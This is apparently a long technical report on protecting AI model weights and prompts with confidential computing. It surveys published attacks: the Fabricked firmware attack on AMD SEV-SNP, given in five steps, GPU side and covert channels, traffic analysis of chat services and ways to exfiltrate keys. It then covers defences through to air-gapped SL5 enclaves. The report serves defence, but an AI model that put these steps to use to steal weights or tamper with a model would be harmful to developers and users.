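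The list has to come from someone who knows where the processors are, usually the cloud company if the server is rented. The list also fails if an insider attacks a listed processor. With TEE.fail, the insider could extract that processor's key and use it elsewhere to produce reports that match the list. With DDRop, the listed processor itself would sign the false measurement, so the insider would not need to extract a key.

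### Changing how memory is protected

Customers can ask operators to switch TDX to cryptographic integrity. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and it blocked the DDRop attack on other tenants' memory. For the insurer, the protection is worth the slightly less reliable error correction. The mode does not stop TEE.fail, which only reads ciphertext, or the DDRop attack that gives a hostile machine a false measurement.

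Encryption with freshness would address the cause of both attacks. The original SGX's write counters would have made TEE.fail's dictionary useless, and its counter tree would have detected DDRop's dropped writes. Chuang and colleagues call for research into how to do this for a terabyte of memory, but expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Even with freshness protection, the memory addresses would still be visible. Lee and colleagues learned about protected programs from the order in which the programs requested memory, without using the memory's contents. Hiding that order would require either a processor that also encrypts or disguises the addresses, or software that requests memory in the same order whatever data it is handling.

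## Flaws in the trusted firmware and in the protected software

Since October 2025, researchers have published several attacks that break into confidential virtual machines on AMD servers without an interposer, using only software the operator already controls. The processor enforces the protection, but the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware still configure hardware that this enforcement depends on. Data can also leak through the approved software inside the virtual machine, which encryption does not prevent.

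### Who sets the routing rules

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. Every request to read or write memory crosses this network, and routing rules send it either to the memory modules or to a device such as a GPU or network card.

AMD lets the motherboard firmware write the device rules when the server starts, because the motherboard's manufacturer knows which devices the board connects. This was reasonable when everyone trusted that firmware, but customers of confidential computing trust neither it nor the hypervisor. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from ETH Zurich, explains that both can still change how the network behaves. AMD's security processor, which starts SEV-SNP and signs attestation reports, relies on the network to deliver its writes to the right place.

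### How Fabricked works

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, showed how an operator could make those writes disappear. Their target was the Reverse Map Table, AMD's record of who owns each page of memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and the security processor fills it in when SEV-SNP starts. The attack has five stages:

1. The operator installs altered motherboard firmware that leaves the routing rules unlocked. Normally they are locked before the operating system starts.
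2. The hypervisor writes its own contents into the memory that will hold the table, which the processor still allows at this point.
3. The hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the table's addresses and leads to a place where no device answers.
4. The security processor starts SEV-SNP and writes the correct table, but its writes follow the device rule and vanish.
5. Start-up finishes without an error, and the hypervisor removes the false rule. The server now uses the operator's table.

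Some of the table's entries protect the memory that holds the table itself. The operator's version of these entries allows writes to that memory, so the hypervisor can later change the owner of any page.

As a simplified example, suppose memory covers addresses 0 to 999 and the table occupies 400 to 499. The attacker adds a device rule for 400 to 499. If a CPU core writes to address 450, the data still reach memory, because the network checks only the memory rules for requests from cores. If the security processor writes to 450, the network checks the device rules first, and the data are lost.

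Schlüter and colleagues discovered this difference by experiment. With overlapping rules in place, a CPU core could still read back a value it had stored. But when a network card tried to use memory, the IOMMU read the table, received only ones and rejected the request. They then tried the same rule on the security processor and found that the table stayed empty.

### What the attack achieved

Schlüter and colleagues used the false table to attack a small record that the security processor keeps for each virtual machine. The record contains the machine's measurement and a bit that permits debugging. The processor encrypts it but does not check whether anyone has altered it, so only the Reverse Map Table keeps the hypervisor from overwriting it.

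In their first test, they overwrote the encrypted block containing the debug bit. As in the DDRop interposer attack, the resulting noise turned debugging on half the time. They repeated this until it worked, which took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials. The host could then use the security processor to decrypt or change any of the victim's memory. The victim had already passed attestation and could not detect this.

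In the second test, the researchers started an approved virtual machine and saved its encrypted measurement. They then started a second, different machine and copied the saved measurement into its record. In every attempt, the security processor signed a report for the second machine that described the approved software.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but no physical access. An intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor would also have to replace that firmware, which many manufacturers make difficult by designing their motherboards to accept only firmware they have signed. This restriction is little obstacle to a large cloud company that designs its own motherboards.

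Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor, on a motherboard that lets its owner install any firmware. They had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4. A mistake could have permanently disabled a rented cloud server, so they did not try the attack on one.

### The fix

Two faults made Fabricked possible. The security processor did not check that the routing rules were locked, and the network applied device rules to writes meant for memory.

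For the first fault, Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the security processor check the lock, or set it, before starting SEV-SNP. The processor must then recheck the rules, because hostile firmware could have added a false one before the lock was set. Fixing the second fault might take only a firmware change, or it might require a new generation of processors. Outsiders cannot tell which, because AMD does not publish the design of this part of the chip.

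AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the missing check and lists firmware that corrects it. It says the problem affects some Zen 5 products, but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so their owners should update too. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, counting serious harm to the integrity of customers' machines but none to confidentiality. This score seems too low for an attack that can read all of a customer's memory.

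### Mior and a comparison with Intel

Attacks on this start-up step continued after the fix for Fabricked. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* had already exploited a moment when the Reverse Map Table could not yet protect itself. Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, followed in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the processor checks its writes by reading the values back. The card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed uninitialised.

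Mior turned on debugging in all 1,000 attempts, even with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. It needs the same control over software as Fabricked, plus a device such as a graphics card, which an operator of AI servers already has. The researchers say the flaw is separate and unrelated to the earlier fix.

Intel does not trust the motherboard firmware either, so it uses its own signed modules and microcode to check how that firmware has configured the server. Schlüter and colleagues could not test these checks because Intel does not document them. They cite a review in which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, found no weakness in TDX that hostile motherboard firmware could exploit, but complained that specifications and source code were missing.

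The closest attack on Intel servers is DDRop, in which De Meulemeester and colleagues also made writes disappear. DDRop needs a board inside each server, whereas an operator could install the firmware for Fabricked on thousands of servers remotely. However, a firmware update can stop Fabricked, while existing Intel servers have no complete defence against DDRop.

### Refusing outdated machines

A firmware update protects a customer only if the operator installs it. A hostile operator has an incentive not to, and could also update a server for an inspection and later restore the old version. The relying party therefore has to refuse to send keys or data to any machine that runs old firmware.

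This works even though Fabricked can forge a measurement, because an AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version. A server with old firmware can misreport its software but should not be able to pass as an updated one. For Fabricked, AMD tells relying parties to require at least version 5 of the SEV-SNP firmware on EPYC 9005 processors, version 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and version 29 on the 7003 series. For that last series, AMD also lists a separate "mitigation bit".

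These updates take months. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first server fix after 115 days and published its bulletin after 254. The timeline was similar for other recent flaws.

| Flaw | Fix for AMD server processors | Public disclosure | Fixes still to come at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | July and October 2025 | January 2026 | Some embedded processors, planned for April 2026 |
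| Fabricked | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | One embedded series, planned for April 2026 |
| Mior | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Platform firmware, planned for December 2026; embedded processors later |

StackWarp is another attack on SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2026) quotes advice that operators consider turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core, for virtual machines whose integrity is especially important.

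The table shows the dates when AMD releases fixes. Servers receive them later, because the motherboard or server maker first has to build AMD's platform firmware into an update for each product, and the operator then has to arrange a restart with its tenants to install it.

Manufacturers usually keep a flaw secret so that operators can update before criminals learn of it. But as Schlüter and colleagues point out, in confidential computing the cloud companies may be the attackers, and they have to hear about the flaw before their customers do. AMD published no bulletin telling customers to raise their minimum version for 139 days after the first Fabricked fix.

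The developer can reduce this delay by requiring the newest firmware as soon as it appears, without waiting for an explanation. The key service would then refuse servers whose operator has not yet installed it, and the insurer's service might stop. When the weights are valuable, risking an interruption is usually better than risking their theft. Updating does not undo an earlier theft, so after a serious flaw the developer should replace any keys that a vulnerable machine held.

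### Changing a model's answers

An attacker who can write to a server's memory may prefer to alter a model instead of stealing it. On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published work with NVIDIA on this risk, which Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as showing how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN that chatbots on hacked hardware could give users faulty and dangerous answers.

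The demonstration assumes that the attacker has already compromised the infrastructure. Eclypsium does not claim in its summary to have defeated confidential computing, so the result is not evidence that such an attack works against a machine with it switched on.

Whether confidential computing would help depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker controls the host's software, GPU confidential computing should keep them from accessing the weights in GPU memory. If they have altered the GPU firmware, the signature check at start-up or the attestation report should reveal the change. If they control the approved program inside the virtual machine, confidential computing offers no protection. An operator using Fabricked would also have access inside the virtual machine and could rewrite prompts and answers in its memory.

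The insurer might notice if the model starts producing nonsense, but probably not if it leaves a single diagnosis out of a summary. Checking the hash of the weights when they load does not detect later changes. The insurer can regularly send test claims with known summaries, though a careful attacker might alter only certain answers. The developer's software can also recompute the hash of the weights in GPU memory from time to time, but this works only if the attacker does not control that software.

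### Leaks from inside the protected machine

AMD's threat model treats the whole virtual machine image as trusted. For an AI service, that means the operating system, the serving program and every library they use. All of this software runs inside the encrypted virtual machine, and any part of it can expose the insurer's claims or the developer's weights.

The serving program processes requests from many users in the same memory, so a bookkeeping bug could send one user's answer to another. A bug might also let an attacker run commands inside the machine by sending a malformed request. The processor would decrypt memory for those commands as it does for the serving program, and the attestation report from start-up would still be valid.

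A library might be malicious. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in many Linux systems. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, cite it as a case in which one compromised package gave an attacker a way into otherwise isolated hosts. The programmer found the backdoor before most production servers had installed the affected versions. If a developer had built one of those versions into an approved image, the image would still have passed attestation.

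Developers can reduce this risk by including fewer libraries, fixing the exact version of each one and waiting before adopting new releases. Blocking outbound connections makes it harder for a backdoor to send data to its author, but an attacker who can reach the service might still use the backdoor to collect data through an ordinary connection to it.

Protected software can leak data through its logs without any attack. Suppose a claim contains a character that the serving program cannot read, and the program writes an error message that quotes the whole line. If the log goes to the operator's monitoring system, the operator can read part of a medical record. The developer can prevent such leaks by allowing only a fixed set of log entries to leave the machine, such as error codes and response times, and by turning off crash dumps, which copy a failed program's memory to a file.

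Finally, an authorised user can take information through the model's answers. An employee of the insurer with permission to query all its claims could ask for them one by one. A customer could also collect a large number of answers and train a cheaper model to imitate the original, a method called distillation. Encryption prevents neither, because each answer goes to someone entitled to receive it. The usual remedies are narrower permissions, limits on the number of requests and checks for unusual patterns. In a confidential service, the operator cannot see the prompts, so any check that reads them has to run inside the protected machine.

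### Scrambling the layout of the weights

Model weights in GPU memory are in plaintext, so anyone who gets past the GPU's access control can read them. CloakLM, which researchers at Georgia Tech published in June 2026, is designed to make data stolen from GPU memory less useful.

The weights are also easy to put together. Serving programs usually load a model's layers in order and store each one in a long unbroken stretch of memory. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM removes it in three ways:

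- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters their two-megabyte memory pages across the GPU and can move them again later. The GPU's page tables still show the serving program an orderly model.
- It fills the unused capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying the memory and makes the link harder to monitor.

CloakLM assumes an attacker outside the serving computer, such as another machine in the data centre, another tenant's GPU on the same fabric or someone with a probe on the PCIe link. Jain and colleagues trust the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers. Anyone who controls the host can read the page tables and put the weights back in order, so CloakLM does not protect against a hostile operator, the threat confidential computing was designed to address.

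To test the defence, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours with the normal layout, but could not rebuild 64 megabytes in that time with CloakLM. CloakLM had reduced the share of the model's address ranges stored in unbroken stretches of memory from 91 to 2 per cent.

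Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages. If the thief has to test complete arrangements, there are 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to try. But if the thief could tell whether one page belongs directly after another, it would take at most 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons to put the pages in order. Patterns in the weights might provide such clues, especially if the developer started from a public model that could serve as a guide. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They accept that attackers may adapt, and they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

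The evidence for protection on the PCIe link is weaker. Jain and colleagues simulated the probe in software and reconstructed a small image classifier, not a language model. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the classifier's two categories. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, a delay that would hardly deter a thief with several hours of access.

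CloakLM adds little overhead. Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte because of the extra traffic, and rearranging the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found no measurable delay in producing answers when they rearranged the pages only once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps.

The CloakLM tests used the L40S, a card without GPU confidential computing. The paper describes the card's memory as HBM, but it is GDDR6 in separate chips. The tests therefore do not show how CloakLM would perform on a confidential H100 or B200, where the added PCIe traffic would have to pass through a much slower encrypted path. That traffic would also be less useful there, because the encryption already hides the weights from a probe. Scattering the pages could still help against an attacker who can read the memory inside the GPU's package, as long as that attacker cannot reach the software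 that keeps track of the layout.

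## What leaks through shared hardware and traffic patterns

Two programs that share hardware can leak information to each other even if neither can read the other's data. If both use the same memory controller, each sometimes has to wait for the other. One program can therefore detect when the other is busy, and for how long, by repeatedly timing its own memory reads. These timings sometimes also reveal what kind of work the other program is doing.

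Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to read the neighbour's data. Encryption hides the text of a medical claim but not how long a model takes to summarise it. An ordinary tenant can make these measurements, whereas matching ciphertexts on the memory bus requires special equipment and timing a GPU's transfers from the host requires privileged access.

### PAGE404 and the GH200's counters

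On NVIDIA's GH200, programs on the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. GPU memory is faster, so the chip counts how often the GPU reads each two-megabyte region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, NVIDIA's driver moves the most recently read 64-kilobyte page into GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who published the PAGE404 attack in October 2026, found that the whole GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight groups of 32. The MIG partitions share them, so a tenant that reads many regions can push out a neighbour's counter, and the neighbour's count then restarts from zero.

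Two cooperating programs can use this as a covert channel. The receiver reads one of its own pages until the count is just below 256, waits a moment, and then makes the last few reads. To send a 1, the sender pushes out the receiver's counter during the wait, so the page stays where it is. To send a 0, the sender does nothing and the page moves. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5 per cent.

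A second channel runs through the driver. The tenants in these tests were containers that shared one driver, which handles page moves one at a time, so one tenant's requests delay another's. The sender signalled bits by causing delays or not. It transmitted about 8,100 bits per second with 4 per cent errors, but only about half the attempts worked.

An attacker can also use both methods to spy on a tenant who is not cooperating. By watching the counters, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified with 94 per cent accuracy which of ten small GPU programs a neighbour was running. They had modified those programs to keep data in CPU memory, because the counters track only reads from CPU memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack would work on a model that fits entirely in GPU memory.

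The driver's delays revealed more, allowing a classifier to distinguish 20 language models with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. The researchers could even use the delays to identify programs that a tenant was running on the CPU alone, with up to 89 per cent accuracy.

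The researchers also estimated how many tokens a small Gemma model had processed, in the prompt and answer combined, with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. They describe this as estimating prompt length, but their 20 prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had 9 to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the length of the answer. The model handled one request at a time, unlike a busy service.

NVIDIA does not treat PAGE404 as a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues correctly reply that the attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, because it works through the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's argument about coarseness is stronger, since none of the tests recovered a prompt or a weight. But the researchers expect finer attacks, which might count a victim's memory accesses to within 5 per cent. They also point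 out that NVIDIA advertises MIG's isolation as complete, so operators may have been relying on more isolation than it provides.

### Earlier leaks between MIG partitions

At least one attack crossed MIG partitions before PAGE404. In 2023, researchers found that MIG did not divide the last level of the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recently used address translations. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) explains that this allowed covert channels between partitions.

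The shared TLB also slows tenants down, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), a paper from two universities and NVIDIA. Its proposed redesign shares entries more flexibly instead of giving each tenant its own, and improved performance by an average of 30.2 per cent. Making a chip faster can therefore conflict with keeping its tenants separate.

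*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that the TLB attack could identify a neighbour's image-recognition model, but only while the model was loading. NVIDIA says it has closed this leak on Hopper GPUs.

One attack targets the large on-chip cache, which MIG divides between partitions. Each time an H100 starts a calculation, it issues memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Barriers in one partition slowed certain reads in another by about 0.7 per cent. One answer from a small language model involved about 19,000 calculations, so the delays formed a recognisable pattern.

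From this pattern, Gu, Levine and colleagues identified 20 language models with an accuracy score of 94 per cent. On one small model, they determined the exact length of answers of 30 to 100 tokens with 97.4 per cent accuracy. This again required the model to handle one request at a time. If it handled several together, an attacker could see the answer lengths but not match each one to a prompt. As a covert channel, the method carried up to 1,570 bits per second, which fell to between 770 and 930 when two other tenants were busy.

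NVIDIA's documents say that its confidential mode mitigates cache attacks between MIG partitions. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test this, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported both confidential mode and MIG. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but this attack needs only a clock. NVIDIA told the researchers that stronger isolation on Blackwell GPUs weakens the signal, and gave no details of any fix for Hopper.

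Dividing more of the chip might not close every channel. *Veiled Pathways* describes leaks between MIG partitions through changes in the memory's clock frequency and through the GPU's video-processing units.

### Leaks between separate GPUs

Tenants with a whole GPU each may still share the server's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an attacker on one GPU time its reads from its own buffer in CPU memory. When a program on another GPU wrote to many memory pages at 4 gigabytes per second, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. Writing at the same speed to only a few pages had almost no effect.

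Song and colleagues traced the difference to the IOMMU. If a GPU uses many pages, the IOMMU has to keep looking up their addresses in tables stored in CPU memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when they turned off the IOMMU's translation, but an operator cannot sensibly do the same because the IOMMU also keeps each GPU out of other tenants' memory.

The attacker could rank a model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). It could also tell with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy whether the model had refused a request, which could reveal to a neighbour that someone had asked for something forbidden. Refusals are detectable because some models refuse in a sentence but answer in several paragraphs.

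The attack works only if the victim's model writes steadily to CPU memory, as models too big for the GPU often do. A standard vLLM set-up, which transferred data in short bursts, did not leak measurably. Even against suitable models, the full attack worked on only about two-thirds of newly started programs.

### Topics and text in encrypted traffic

Someone watching the network can infer the length of each token in a chat service's answer without sharing a server with the victim. Chat services usually stream answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each token but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so a longer token makes a longer message.

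*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of these messages reveal the topic of a prompt. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and sent each one many times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic.

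They scored each classifier on how many target conversations it found and how often its alarms were right. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. According to the paper, scores reached more than 98 per cent for 17 models, but its results list only 13 at 98 or higher. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or then considered a case in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about a chosen topic.

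That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The paper's figures are consistent with a test on roughly 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among those would equal more than four in 10,000, and an eavesdropper who finds 20 per cent of target conversations would have only a one-in-five chance of catching the single target conversation. One mistake in the test would therefore have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. Both documents warn that the estimates are projections. A real attack could also be more accurate than the test, because the classifiers improved with more training data and an eavesdropper could watch the same person for months.

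McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each message, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Mistral added a similar field, and xAI deployed a fix. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

| Countermeasure, tested on GPT-4o mini | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
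| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the risk on Azure no longer practical, although the remaining scores look high. The projections partly support this view. If an eavesdropper wanted to find a tenth of the target conversations with a model that scored 93.4 per cent, only about one alarm in 43 would be correct. The countermeasures also helped GPT-4o mini unusually little, and sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most other models.

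Traffic can reveal the text of an encrypted answer as well as its topic. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already reconstructed answers from the lengths of their tokens. They gave the sequence of lengths to a language model, which inferred likely sentences. Many providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, were vulnerable until the researchers told them about the problem.

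Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the kind of prompt, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7 per cent. They also identified which of ten tasks a team of AI agents was doing, with accuracy of up to 90.7 per cent. These were open models on the researchers' own server, so the results do not measure how well commercial providers' fixes work. The researchers also cite a newer attack, NetEcho, that reconstructs both prompts and answers.

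Confidential computing does not change the size or timing of messages, so if the insurer's staff stream summaries from the model, someone on the network could run the same analysis.

### How much data could get out

The hardware attacks above revealed which program or model was running, how long its answers were and whether it had refused a request. None recovered a full prompt or any model weights without the victim's cooperation. To send out the data itself, an attacker needs a program inside the victim's protected space, perhaps in a malicious library. That program could use a covert channel even if network rules blocked all its outbound connections.

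Covert channels are too slow for large files. At 8,500 bits per second, one gigabyte (8 billion bits) would take about 11 days, and the 400 gigabytes of weights in the insurer's model would take about 12 years. An encryption key is much smaller and would take far less time.

| Covert channel | Bits per second | Time for 1 gigabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE404, two groups of counters | 15,500 | 6 days | 0.02 seconds |
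| PAGE404, one group of counters | 8,500 | 11 days | 0.03 seconds |
| PAGE404, driver delays | 8,100 | 11 days | 0.03 seconds |
| Memory barriers between MIG partitions | 1,570 | 59 days | 0.2 seconds |
| CPU memory shared by separate GPUs | 20 | 13 years | 13 seconds |

The times for PAGE404 do not include error correction, but sending a key several times would still take well under a second. A thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the key, so even the slowest channel could be enough to steal a model.

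Some timing leaks can also expose prompts to an attacker who has no program running on the server. Serving programs often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in their review of earlier attacks, someone using the same server can send a guessed opening and see whether the answer arrives unusually fast. If it does, another user has probably sent the same words. The insurer's prompts might all begin with the same instructions followed by a patient's name, which would make guessing easier.

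### Remedies and their costs

**No sharing.** Giving each tenant a separate server removes all the hardware channels described here, but is the most expensive remedy. Separate GPUs in one server stop the leaks between MIG partitions but not the leak through CPU memory. To address that leak, Song and colleagues recommend placing tenants on different memory controllers, for example by giving each tenant one of the server's two CPU sockets. In their test, a victim on the other controller changed the attacker's read times by less than a nanosecond. This needs no new hardware, but it limits how freely the operator can assign GPUs. A service that stores the openings of prompts can similarly keep a separate store for each customer, but it must then repeat work when two customers use the same opening.

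To fix PAGE404 without giving up MIG, NVIDIA would have to divide the counters and the driver between partitions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that virtual GPUs give each tenant a separate driver, but the leak might reappear in the host software that manages those drivers. They also cite MIGraine, an attack that works between MIG partitions even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

**Added noise.** Random delays make each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can average many measurements. Suppose reusing stored work makes an answer 5 milliseconds faster, and the operator adds random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The attacker learns little from one measurement. But the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so after 400 of them it is 20 ÷ √400 = 1 millisecond, and the 5-millisecond difference is clear.

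*Where the Savings Go* (2026) calculates how long the delays must be to hide reused work. The delays had to be 9 to 16 times as long as the time difference they were hiding, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer on average, to leave an attacker only a small advantage over guessing. They had to be 38 times as long against an attacker who compared the earliest answers instead of averaging. With delays that long, the operator might do better to stop reusing work between customers.

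Adding noise on the GPU also has a high overhead. Gu, Levine and colleagues suggest that a tenant could hide its real memory barriers by issuing random ones. The random barriers barely affect other partitions, but they greatly slow the tenant's own memory operations unless the tenant pays for a second partition and issues them from there.

Padding and constant timing make every case look the same. This works better than adding noise, which an attacker can average out over many measurements. Programmers already write encryption software this way, but it is harder to do for a language model, because its answers vary in length.

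Suppose the insurer's answers average 250 tokens and never exceed 1,000. Padding every answer to 1,000 tokens would add only a few kilobytes of network traffic per answer, but a tenant on the same chip could still see when the model stops generating. To hide that, the insurer would have to run the model for 1,000 steps every time, which would take about four times the GPU capacity.

The operator can reduce the overhead by padding only where there is a secret to protect. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that does this for stored prompt openings. It looks for groups of requests that appear to be attempts to guess the same text, and delays their answers until nearly all of them take as long as a slow answer would. Delaying only the first token would not be enough, because the model keeps working during the delay and the timing of the later tokens would reveal this. Versions of the delay with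 less overhead left differences that an attacker could still exploit.

If nobody is waiting for its summaries, the insurer can limit leakage more easily by sending claims in large batches and having the service return complete answers at fixed times, all padded to the same size. Network observers would then see neither individual tokens nor the length of any answer, and a neighbour on the same hardware would have trouble matching activity to a particular claim. A doctor who needs a summary during an appointment cannot wait for the next batch, so for that service the insurer would have to pay for separate hardware or accept some leakage.

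## Separating whole networks and buildings to protect model weights

An intelligence service trying to steal a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, has more options than the attackers considered so far. It can bribe a technician, place an agent among the developer's staff, alter servers before delivery and stockpile unpublished software flaws, then combine these methods. Confidential computing blocks few of them. The loss would also be greater, because a thief with the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

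Developers that want to keep out states therefore need separation on a larger scale than a single server. Current proposals put the weights on their own network, in a building designed to keep out spies.

### Five security levels

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers each should stop.

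| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Storage on servers only, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
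| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or special tamperproof devices |

The higher levels also require independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

Confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that it was an important next step, but set three conditions:

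- The trusted execution environment must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that environment and stay there.
- The environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not meet the first condition. Interposer attacks have since shown that the server CPUs those GPUs rely on do not meet it either. The second condition rules out running a key service on the developer's own machines.

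In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. For models that serve customers, it proposed a device based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it. The device would hold the whole model and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing version. The specification also needs work, because it calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard that has only four levels.

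### Weight Enclaves

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre companies and security specialists, published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. This first draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

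The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their design would not suit the insurer, because it could not send medical claims to a model on a network with no outside connections.

That network, the SL5 Network, is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted lines. Each line has two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

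The SL5 Network contains smaller networks called *Weight Enclaves*, which hold the weights and every system that needs to read them directly. Each enclave must be in a single building. It runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and engineers cannot write and run programs there interactively. If a model designs an experiment, the experiment's code runs on restricted machines elsewhere in the network.

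Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but also describe connections for installing code and sending requests to the model. Answers therefore leave the enclave over a network, and hardware limits how much data can leave that way. Larger transfers, such as a copy of the weights for a second enclave, must travel on encrypted physical media.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence:

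- Entrances have two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and they must escort all other visitors.
- Wireless devices are banned, as are cameras and microphones.
- Shielding blocks the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which can reveal the data it is processing. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which reduces the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.
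- Network cables from an enclave run through hardened, alarmed conduits once they leave the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted.

The escorts and the two-person rule would make it much harder for a technician to fit an interposer. They would not stop one hidden in a server before delivery, so the draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays.

### The cap on outgoing data

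The limit on outgoing data is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for it, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the likely attackers.

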